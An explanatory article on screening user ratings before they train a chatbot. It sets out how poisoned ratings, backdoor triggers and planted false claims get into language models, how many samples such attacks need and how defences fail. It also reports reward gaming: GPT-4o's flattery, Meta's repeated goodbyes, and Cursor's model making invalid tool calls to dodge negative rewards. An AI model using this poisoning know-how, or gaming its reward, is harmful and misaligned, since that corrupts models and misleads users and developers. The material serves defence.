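# Filtering User Feedback Before It Trains a Language Model

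## How user feedback enters training and what a filter inspects

Filtering user feedback means screening people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, and their other reactions to those answers, before a developer trains the chatbot on them. Several large companies train on such feedback because it is cheap to collect, arrives constantly, and comes from the people the product is for. But anyone with an account can submit it, and some may want to change the model rather than report what they thought of an answer. What these people submit is usually called *poisoned feedback*. A *data-level filter* checks conversations, labels or accounts to decide what enters training. What it can catch depends on what the company records about each rating and how training uses that rating, so this section follows a single thumbs-up from the button to the model.

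### From the button to the record

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and presses thumbs up on the answer. The company can then record the prompt, the answer, the *label* (the judgement attached to the answer, here "thumbs up"), the account and the time.

Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. LMSYS (2023), the research group behind it, released 33,000 real records of this kind. Each holds the names of the two models, the full conversation text, the visitor's vote, an anonymised user ID, a timestamp, and tags for language and toxic content. Each record is therefore a *preference pair*, meaning two answers to the same prompt plus a label marking which is better.

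When a user rates an answer, the company usually collects the whole conversation along with the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation when a user rates a ChatGPT answer, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for the chatbot Claude, in which the company stores the full conversation for up to five years and de-links it from the user's ID before using it. A filter that checks for accounts acting together has to know which ratings came from the same person, so it must run before the de-linking or use a pseudonym that remains afterwards, like the anonymised ID in the LMSYS data.

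A training example leaves out much of the record it came from. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a production system at Meta that learns from "Love" reactions, the heart a user can attach to an answer. Each training example consists of up to ten turns of conversation history, the latest prompt, the answer, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the answer got a heart. It doesn't include the account or the time. A 0 usually means only that the user did nothing.

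Only about 0.1% of the model's messages receive a heart, so Han and colleagues upsampled these messages to 10% of a dataset of one million examples. This is reasonable with sparse data, but it makes hearts about a hundred times more common in the training set than in the traffic, and any dishonest hearts that enter the dataset are upsampled as much as honest ones.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

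*Explicit* feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or an emoji. *Implicit* feedback is behaviour from which the developer infers a judgement. Han and colleagues list some candidates: whether the user carries on with the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, whether the user comes back the next day. (They call the Love reaction itself implicit. Most people would call it explicit, since the user has to press and hold the answer to leave one.)

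Implicit signals are far more plentiful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of two large public chat logs, found that feedback makes up more than half of what users write in the later turns of long conversations. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort this feedback into five types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, asking for clarification, and expressing approval. Developers can also use signals other than text. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowd workers and used the data to raise a preference-prediction model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

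Implicit feedback comes without an explicit rating, so another program, typically a language model that reads the user's reply, has to produce the label. A filter then has to account for that program's mistakes as well as the user's intentions. An odd label is weak evidence of bad intent, because much honest feedback reflects personal preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should have been vegan. When they had a model judge whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, only 47.9% passed. A human annotator agreed with 86.1% of a sample of those verdicts.

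### Training through a reward model

Feedback can enter a chat model by two routes. The older one uses a *reward model*, a second model that learns from labels to score answers. Its scores then guide the chat model's training.

For preference pairs the standard starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into choice probabilities. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ the answer the user preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The probability of the user's choice is

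$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training adjusts the scores so as to lower the average, over all pairs, of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred rice answer at 1.2 and the other at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model assigns the user's choice a probability of $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If a careless or malicious rater had flipped the label, the gap would be −0.8, the probability of the recorded choice would drop to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17.

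The slope of the loss matters more than its size. It equals one minus the probability of the recorded choice, so the honest label pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.31, while the flipped label pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.69, about 2.2 times as hard. This is desirable when labels are honest, because surprising labels are more informative, but it helps the attacker when labels are poisoned.

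A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the Bradley-Terry loss, which compares two answers, doesn't apply directly. Han and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict the probability that an answer will get a heart, and used that probability as the score.

The developer then trains the chat model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developer has the model write answers to a prompt, rates them with a set of reward signals, and updates the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. User feedback is normally one signal among several. In the Meta system, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and predicted hearts had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. In live tests, those two versions drew 9.7% and 28% more Love reactions than a version trained without the hearts signal. Optimising too hard for hearts also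 produced repetitive sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!".

In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The model became markedly more flattering, and the company began rolling the update back three days later. OpenAI thinks several changes, including the new signal, combined to cause this. Nothing in its account suggests that the raters were malicious, so a filter for poisoned feedback would presumably have let nearly all of their ratings through.

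Some developers limit their use of user signals because the signals are biased. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's conversational characters, lists several biases in thumbs-up data. Users often skip the button when the model asks a useful clarifying question, and tend to press it at the end of a chat, when they are saying thank you. The share of positive labels also varies a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the type of chat. The developers eventually used these signals only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers, and did not train the model to maximise them directly.

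### Training directly on the labels

The second route skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO. For each preference pair, training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. A pair counts for more when the model's current ranking of the two answers contradicts the label.

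KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only one answer marked good or bad, which is what a thumbs button supplies. Training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to a baseline that reflects how far the model as a whole has drifted from its frozen copy. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that single marks are cheaper and more abundant than pairs. They found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

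DPO gives a pair close to the maximum weight when its label contradicts an ordering that the model is already confident about. KTO instead shrinks an example's weight towards zero when its label is far too hard or far too easy for the model to fit. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as partial protection against mislabelled data, with the drawback that training can also ignore hard examples that are labelled correctly. It is not a reliable defence against poisoned feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that such feedback could plant false claims in a model under KTO, and that the attack also worked under DPO.

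### What an ordinary user controls

Hillel and colleagues also give the clearest description of what an attacker with a normal account can do. The attacker chooses the prompt and the label, but the developer's model writes the answer. Much of the earlier work on poisoned preference data assumed that the attacker could write the answers too, so its success rates don't directly apply to attacks made through a feedback button.

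Users can rate only answers the model gave, but they can strongly influence those answers through the prompts they choose, then reward the ones that suit their purpose. A poisoned record still contains both the model's answer and the prompt that produced it, so a filter can inspect both. Users also decide whether to rate, when, and from how many accounts. With hearts on one message in a thousand, the few people who react have a large influence on training.

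### Why defences from federated learning do not fit

A lot of research on poisoned training concerns *federated learning*, where the data stay on many separate devices. Each device trains on its own data and sends a server an *update*, a long list of proposed changes to the model's parameters, and the server combines the updates. Defences in this field compare the updates with one another. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed Krum, a rule that keeps the update closest to its nearest neighbours; its guarantee requires more than $2f+2$ devices to withstand $f$ bad ones. When a developer collects ratings centrally, it trains on batches that mix many users' ratings, so no update belongs to any one person. The developer could compute an update for each account, but an account with three ratings on unrelated questions would yield mostly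 noise. Comparing updates would also fail against a large enough campaign. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that no combining rule can be robust once half of the inputs are malicious. Fifty fake accounts would pass that threshold on an obscure question that only six honest users had rated.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) shows that a few fake participants can be enough to corrupt a model. In one experiment, ten honest devices trained a model to read handwritten digits, and each held examples of only one digit. Two fake devices then joined with pictures of 1s labelled as 7s, and the final model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s. The fakes were only two of the twelve participants, but they outnumbered the one honest device that held 1s.

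Fung and colleagues reversed Krum's logic by reducing the influence of devices whose updates look too alike. The idea carries over reasonably well to ratings, with accounts in place of devices, but it can also penalize honest people, who often agree. In *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) note that rules like Krum assume honest updates resemble each other, which fails when people have different values. They call telling poison from honest disagreement an open problem. A company with central records can read the conversations, which is a large advantage over a federated server that never sees the data.

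### What a filter can inspect, and how to score it

The evidence available to a filter comes from three places.

- **Content and label.** Does the conversation look like an attempt to draw out a particular answer, and does the label fit the answer's quality? One record is enough to ask this.
- **Accounts and timing.** Do several accounts that appear independent reward the same unusual thing, or act within the same few hours? This takes many records and some form of user ID.
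- **Effect on the model.** Which labels, if they counted for less, would make a bad behaviour weaker? Influence scores estimate this, and they need access to a trained model.

Two rates measure how well each of these checks works. The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned items that the filter flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest items that it flags. Here is an invented example in which 100 of 100,000 ratings are poisoned.

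| | Flagged | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned ratings | 90 | 10 | Detection rate: 90% |
| 99,900 honest ratings | 999 | 98,901 | False-positive rate: 1% |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged ratings are poisoned, or about one in twelve, even though both rates look good. Honest ratings are so common that 1% of them far outnumber 90% of the poisoned ones. If the company drops whatever the filter flags, it loses 1% of its honest data. That loss does more harm if the 999 flagged honest ratings come mostly from users with unusual needs or from speakers of a less common language, because the model then stops learning from them. If people review the flags by hand, they read about eleven honest ratings for every poisoned one.

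Both rates also depend on what is counted, such as accounts or ratings. A filter that catches 90% of the fake accounts may still pass most of the poisoned ratings if the accounts it missed submitted the most ratings. In the example above, a detection rate of 90% leaves ten poisoned ratings, which is a good result only if it takes many more than ten to change the model's behaviour.

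## How much bad feedback it takes to change a model

Hillel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how many poisoned ratings it takes to change a model. They tested an attacker who had only an ordinary account.

### Planting a claim through ratings

Hillel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They tried to plant facts about imaginary animals, false financial news (for instance, that the S&P 500 had dropped 9%), and a habit of writing code that skips a standard security check. The usual training set held 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings from GPT-4. The feedback logs were therefore simulated, with no real users.

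The attacker can't write the false claim into an answer, so the model has to produce it. The study's prompts sometimes drew out the false claim and sometimes a normal answer, and the simulated attacker upvoted the false claim and downvoted the normal answer. Zephyr produced the false claim in 68% of attempts, Qwen in 47%, and GPT-5, a far stronger model that the team tested only on this step, in 43%. Greater capability doesn't seem to offer much protection at this step.

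To find the upper limit of the attack's effect, the team also trained Zephyr on 200 examples written by an attacker with access to the training data. The model then picked the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. With ratings alone, the attack raised the rate at which the model picked the false claim about an imaginary animal from 5% to 51%, and a stronger version raised it to 65%. The model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark stayed around 60%, so a developer who ran only standard benchmarks would not have noticed a problem.

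However, each of these questions had only two options, so a model that guesses will score 50%. Before the attack, the model strongly favored the right answer. At 51% it no longer did, which is a real harm, but it hadn't clearly adopted the false answer. The 65% figure is better evidence of a planted belief.

The best-known result concerns how well ordinary ratings dilute poisoned ones, and it comes from the financial news test. The model started from a worse baseline there, picking the false headline 34% of the time without any poisoned ratings. After training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, it picked the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and cancels little of that push. One person could submit a hundred ratings in an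 afternoon, although a company that trains on a sample of its traffic would pick up only some of them.

| What the attacker tried to plant | Poisoned items / all items | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animal (KTO) | 200 / 2,000 | 51–65%, from 5% | Model kept its normal answer |
| Imaginary animal (DPO) | 200 / 2,000 | 11% | 5% |
| False financial news (KTO) | 200 / 2,000 | 80.7%, from 34% | Model kept its normal answer |
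| False financial news, diluted (KTO) | 100 / 10,100 | 73%, from 34% | – |
| False facts, heavy poisoning (KTO) | 5,000 / 10,000 | – | 16% |
| Insecure code (KTO) | 200 / 2,000 | 53% | 60% |

### Weaker results in open-ended answers and under DPO

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the team asked open questions about the imaginary animal or the stock market, the false claims mostly did not appear. They tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 items with up to 40% of them poisoned, and the model still answered from what it had learned before. The false claims appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, where they turned up in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues expect that still more poisoned feedback would close the gap. They may be right, but an ordinary user could not supply half of all the training data.

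With insecure code, by contrast, the standard 200 poisoned items led the model to write the vulnerable pattern in 60% of its open-ended solutions. This is probably because the model already knew how to write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to make one way more likely, whereas a new fact has to replace something the model has already learned. If that is right, the most worrying attacks are those that make an existing behaviour more common, such as a preference for one product or a slant on a political question. A multiple-choice test of invented facts is a poor measure of how well such attacks work.

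The two columns of the table describe models that were trained differently, which may also explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test. For the open-ended tests, the team used a fifth of the learning rate and three passes over the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable to the one under KTO, but they report 11% in multiple choice under DPO, against 51–65% under KTO. It is unclear from their wording whether 11% is the rate itself or the rise from the starting rate, but it is small either way. This is a little surprising, since DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model's own ranking. But the attacker's prompts leave the model roughly undecided between the two answers, so there is no firm ranking to contradict. One setting on a 7B model is weak evidence that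 DPO is safer.

### Number or share

A hundred poisoned items among 10,000 ordinary ones is about 1%. In Meta's training set of hearts, which had a million examples, a hundred would be 0.01%. A hundred might still be enough to attack the larger set if success depends on the number of poisoned items, but the attacker would need about 10,000 if it depends on their share. Published experiments support both answers, but they measured quite different things.

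The main evidence on the number of bad examples needed comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents taught the models a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Here, the behaviour was writing gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

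Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training in which a developer adapts a finished model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs on a different backdoor. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data.

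By contrast, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. They were trying to make the model fond of something, such as Catholicism, in general rather than only in response to a trigger.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, also describe damage in terms of share. Their measure is the relative rise in perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary clean text), and they found that it follows

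$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training text, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. This is general damage to the model, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid. And because they compared models that had trained on the same amount of text, a larger share always meant a larger number too. The experiment can't tell the two apart.

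The Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section suggests how both findings can hold. Suppose that on a single question $n_p$ poisoned labels prefer the false answer and $n_h$ honest labels prefer the true one, and let $d$ be the reward model's score for the false answer minus its score for the true one. The total loss on these labels is

$$-n_p \log \sigma(d) - n_h \log \sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when

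$$\sigma(d) = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_h}.$$

Under this formula, the probability that the reward model prefers the false answer equals the poisoned share of the labels on that question. Labels on other questions have no effect. For example, a hundred honest ratings of a false claim about the S&P 500 would offset a hundred poisoned ones, but even ten thousand honest ratings of recipes and cover letters would not help correct the claim.

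When nobody honest has rated the question, $n_h$ is zero and no honest labels counteract the poisoned ones. The effect then depends only on how far training moves the model before it stops, which depends on the number of poisoned labels. This is usually the case with a backdoor, because honest data doesn't contain the trigger. It also fits the fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, who added one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example and made up the rest of the clean data from harmless instructions. The clean data most similar to the poison therefore grew in proportion to it, and most of the other clean data was unrelated. A general fondness with no trigger is different because it can show up in almost any answer, so almost any clean example may counteract it.

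The formula treats each question separately, but training a real model on one question also affects its answers to others, and training normally stops well short of the minimum. Still, the number of honest labels on the topics an attacker might pick, which the formula gives developers to watch, is a better quantity than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. There may be thousands of honest labels on a popular topic but only six on an obscure one.

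Adding clean data can make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model had written the lists for a user called Michael, under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and after training on them alone the model never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

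Clarke and colleagues attribute this result to the contrast between the poisoned and clean examples. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always occur together, so the model can learn to associate the German with the task and show no German influence when later given a different task. The clean examples have the same task without the name or the German influence, so only the name can explain the difference. The experiment did not use user ratings, the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones closely, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a batch of suspicious feedback by training on that batch alone, because it may look harmless by itself but do damage once the developer mixes it with other users' feedback.

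The effect of a given number of poisoned examples also depends on which examples they are. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same, and varied only which examples were poisoned. Across three backdoor tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Figures like "250 documents" or "100 ratings" therefore describe particular attacks, and a careful attacker could probably achieve more with the same number of examples than tests using randomly chosen ones suggest. No experiment has yet established a safe number of poisoned ratings for a production chatbot.

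### Harm from honest feedback

The two best-documented cases in which user feedback damaged a deployed or live-tested chatbot involved no known attacker. After the April 2025 update, GPT-4o flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, before the full rollback, which took about a day.

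OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including the thumbs signal, each looked good alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift, but it gives no figure for how much of the change came from ratings.

The checks before launch shared the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The users liked it, but a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will do well in a test that counts them, so the test was poorly suited to revealing the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear), and it went with the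 users' response and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions provides numbers missing from OpenAI's account. Han and colleagues found that answers containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one as they sign off. Without the hearts signal, 0.72% of the model's answers contained the word. The share rose to 2.0% with the signal at a weight of 0.1, and to 2.8% at 0.3. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model without the signal.

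Besides the decline in manners, helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the milder version and 16% in the stronger one, and safety scores also dropped. The stronger version received 28% more hearts, but that was only about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

The reward model had correctly learned what people put hearts on. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But people put hearts on goodbyes, so training produced many more goodbyes than anyone wanted. Meta later had the same problem with thumbs-up ratings. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, these ratings reproduced the kind of sycophancy that OpenAI had reported.

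A filter for malicious feedback would have been of little use against the goodbyes, as with the flattery. Someone who puts a heart on a friendly goodbye is giving an honest opinion of an answer that suited the conversation, and both the conversation and the account look normal. Tracing the "bye" habit to its source would lead to thousands of well-meaning people. Han and colleagues did try filtering to reduce a related bias. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a proper one, so the reward model learned to give refusals lower scores. Removing some of these examples with a safety classifier helped only marginally, and the team went back to training on nearly everything and relying on a separate safety reward. Giving the hearts signal less weight worked better against the goodbyes, and at a weight of 0.1 the repetitive ones did not appear.

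### The record of real campaigns

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a group changing a commercial chatbot through its rating buttons. Han and colleagues describe user feedback in production as "occasionally adversarial" and left adversarial examples in their training data, but they don't say how common these were or whether any of the users behind them were working together.

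The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Outsiders can't see the ratings, and companies have little reason to publish an attack they have found. The effect of a successful campaign on a narrow topic might also look like an ordinary error. The GPT-4o update changed the model's manner towards everyone, which is why people noticed it within days. A slant in the model's answers about one small company could go unnoticed for much longer.

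The usual historical example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Tay is a poor guide to rating campaigns, because many of its worst posts came from a feature that let users dictate a sentence for it to repeat. But it does show that a crowd will organise to corrupt a chatbot for fun.

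Some groups publish misleading text on the web in the hope that AI companies will collect it. This is a separate problem from bad feedback, because the text enters through the web crawl and never passes through a filter on user feedback. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large set of pro-Russian news sites with few human readers. Several research groups suspect that it writes mainly for web crawlers and chatbots. Text of this kind can have lasting effects. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted in 0.1% of a model's pretraining text survived later training on clean data, including preference tuning.

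## Setting up the pipeline with records, caps and ordered checks

If someone notices that a chatbot has been favouring one small company for months, the developer has to find the ratings responsible among perhaps millions. It can search only by what it recorded when each rating arrived. Before running any detector, the developer therefore has to decide what to record, how long to wait and how much any one account may contribute.

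### What to record with each label

The conversation and the label are the minimum. A few more fields take little space and allow checks that are otherwise impossible.

| Record | What it makes possible | What it costs in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Account pseudonym | Counting labels per account and comparing accounts | Ties one person's rated conversations together |
| Account age at the time of rating | Delaying or discounting labels from new accounts | Little, if stored as a range such as "under 30 days" |
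| Time of rating | Finding bursts, or removing everything from a bad week | Shows a person's daily routine, though less so if rounded to the hour |
| Model version | Matching the label to the model that wrote the answer | Almost nothing |
| Prompt source (typed, suggested by the app, opened from a shared link) | Finding many ratings that started from one prompt | Can show who shares links with whom |
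| IP address and device | Linking accounts that share equipment | High, since it can reveal location and household |

The developer should also save the server's copy of the answer, not the text the user's app sends back with the rating. Otherwise, an attacker could use a modified app to submit invented answers as training examples. Being able to write training examples made the attack by Hillel and colleagues much stronger.

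The source of a prompt matters most when users write instructions for each other's chats. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a Meta product in which users create characters for other people to chat with, and the reward models take a character's instructions as input along with the conversation. The character's writer influences answers that other people will rate, so the record should identify both the writer and the rater.

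Large providers probably hold most of these records already. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists device identifiers, IP addresses and interaction logs among the data its apps collect. But providers restrict how records are linked to a person. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, and OpenAI separates conversations from accounts before using them to improve its models. Anthropic says it does not combine a user's feedback with their other conversations, which seems to rule out judging a rater by the rest of their chats.

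A keyed pseudonym is a reasonable compromise. The company runs the account ID through a one-way function with a secret key and stores only the output beside the label. The same account always produces the same pseudonym, so a filter can count and compare labels by account, but the training team can't trace the pseudonym to a name. Only a small security team holds the key. Changing the key every few months protects users further, but it also prevents the filter from linking a patient attacker's activity before and after each change. Under EU law, the pseudonym is still personal data for a company that can reverse it, so the company must still honour deletion requests.

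### Finding and removing labels later

Each training run needs a manifest, which lists every example it used and how much each one counted. If the developer repeats some examples, as Meta did with hearts, the manifest has to include the repeats.

Deleting a poisoned label from storage does not undo what a model learned from it. Likewise, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat is left out of future training but stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models. To reverse a label's effect, the developer has to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the model trained on the label, then train again without it. This requires having kept the checkpoint, the manifest and the rest of the data.

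Keeping different records for different lengths of time also helps. When Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A feedback filter could likewise keep scores and pseudonyms longer than conversations, because they reveal much less and may be enough to show later that forty accounts behaved alike.

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the records. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, proposes that AI companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way. A company could then filter out poisoned data before training, or save all the data and use it to guide later audits of the finished model. Forethought is worried that insiders, foreign governments or misaligned AI systems could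 plant a secret loyalty in a model, which is a very different threat from ordinary users rating responses. But the proposal is relevant to feedback because someone with access to the training store could add forged ratings after every filter had run. Comparing the manifest with a tamper-proof log of incoming ratings would expose the forged ones.

One standard design gives each log entry a fingerprint computed from its contents and from the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing or inserting an old entry alters every later fingerprint, so anyone who saved a recent one can detect the change. The company can still delete conversations on request if it stores them elsewhere and keeps only the fingerprints in the log. Mixing a random value into each fingerprint prevents anyone from guessing the text behind it.

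As an outsider, Forethought guesses that frontier companies currently audit their finished models without keeping such records. It thinks they will more likely than not have tamper-proof tracking by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, partly because AI will have made the engineering faster.

### How long to hold feedback

Holding feedback for a while before training gives patterns time to appear. Forty accounts that reward the same odd claim may look unremarkable on the first day but suspicious after three weeks. The drawback is that the model trains on older data.

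Meta grouped its preference data into dated batches, and the four from late 2024 were between 25 and 41 days apart. On comparisons where annotators judged existing chats, a reward model trained on everything up to one batch predicted only 56–62% of the choices in the next, where guessing would get 50%. Once training included that next batch, accuracy on it rose to 72–74%. In a live test, a chat model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic scored 10.6% higher on Meta's measure of how much active users engaged than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. These comparisons involve data a month or more out of date, so they are weak evidence about the effect of holding feedback for one or two weeks. A company that trains monthly could probably hold most of its feedback for that long with little harm.

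Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, works much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects users' responses to a model, turns them into rewards, trains on them and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. This speed keeps the model in training nearly the same as the one that produced the data, which makes noisy rewards easier to learn from. Cursor runs each checkpoint through evaluation suites before release, but Jackson and colleagues do not mention any screening for dishonest users, and five hours leaves little time for it. If Cursor discovered a poisoned batch a week later, it might already have built 33 more checkpoints on top of it, and users would have spent that week responding to those checkpoints' answers.

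The holding period can vary by account and topic. A company could release labels from long-standing accounts on well-covered topics within a day, and keep labels from new accounts or on obscure topics for a month. An attacker who learns the rule can let accounts age before using them, but this slows the attack. Holding doesn't help with honest feedback of the kind that made GPT-4o flattering, because waiting would reveal nothing suspicious.

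### Meta's three curation phases

*CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's characters and explains in unusual detail how the company turns live chats into a training set. The daily traffic is far too large to use in full, so Meta reduces it in three phases.

The first phase filters for privacy and safety. Rules and models search for high-risk identifiers to keep personal details from reaching annotators or training, and safety classifiers screen the sampled traffic. Similar classifiers run when a user creates a character. The system automatically rejects any character that breaks a required safety rule, and people decide the ambiguous cases. The section on safety and privacy describes no check for dishonest ratings.

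If a feedback filter also failed closed, it would drop every label it could not score, including labels in languages it handles badly. Dropping data can also distort what the model learns. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures. A feedback filter could create the same problem if the answers it discards share a feature that the model controls.

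In phase two, Meta prunes near-duplicate prompts. A small model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and a clustering step groups nearby prompts and removes some from each group. This would shrink a poisoning campaign that repeated one prompt, but it would not change the share of poisoned labels within a topic. Suppose a cluster contains 50 poisoned labels and 6 honest ones, and the pipeline keeps five at random. On average, between four and five of those will be poisoned, the same 89% as before pruning.

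Pruning also removes evidence that accounts are linked, so the account checks should run first, on the full traffic. If fifty accounts ask nearly the same question and the pipeline keeps only five of the prompts, a later search for linked accounts can no longer detect the pattern. For the same reason, when the safety filter removes a conversation, the pipeline should keep the pseudonym, the time and the reason for removal.

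Phase three samples from what remains. At least 10% of the samples must be the first turn of a conversation, and no single character may account for more than 3% of the conversations. Meta also monitors or adjusts the mix of languages, regions, user goals, conversation lengths and difficulty.

Meta says the 3% cap is meant to help the model learn from many personas and not mostly from the favourites. It would be a weak defence against poisoning. In a set of 100,000 conversations, 3% is 3,000, many more than the 100 or 200 poisoned ratings that worked in the experiments of Hillel and colleagues. The cap also applies to each character, not each person, so one person could stay under it by spreading ratings over several characters.

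### Caps per account

Limiting how much each account can contribute is an old idea in spam filtering. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". These attempts are the closest well-documented parallel to a campaign against a chatbot's rating buttons. Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, either by limiting the number of examples per user or by giving a user's reports less weight as they report more.

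If an attacker needs $N$ poisoned labels in the training set and each account may contribute at most $c$, the attack takes at least $N/c$ accounts. For example, an attacker who needs 200 labels under a cap of five needs at least 40 accounts.

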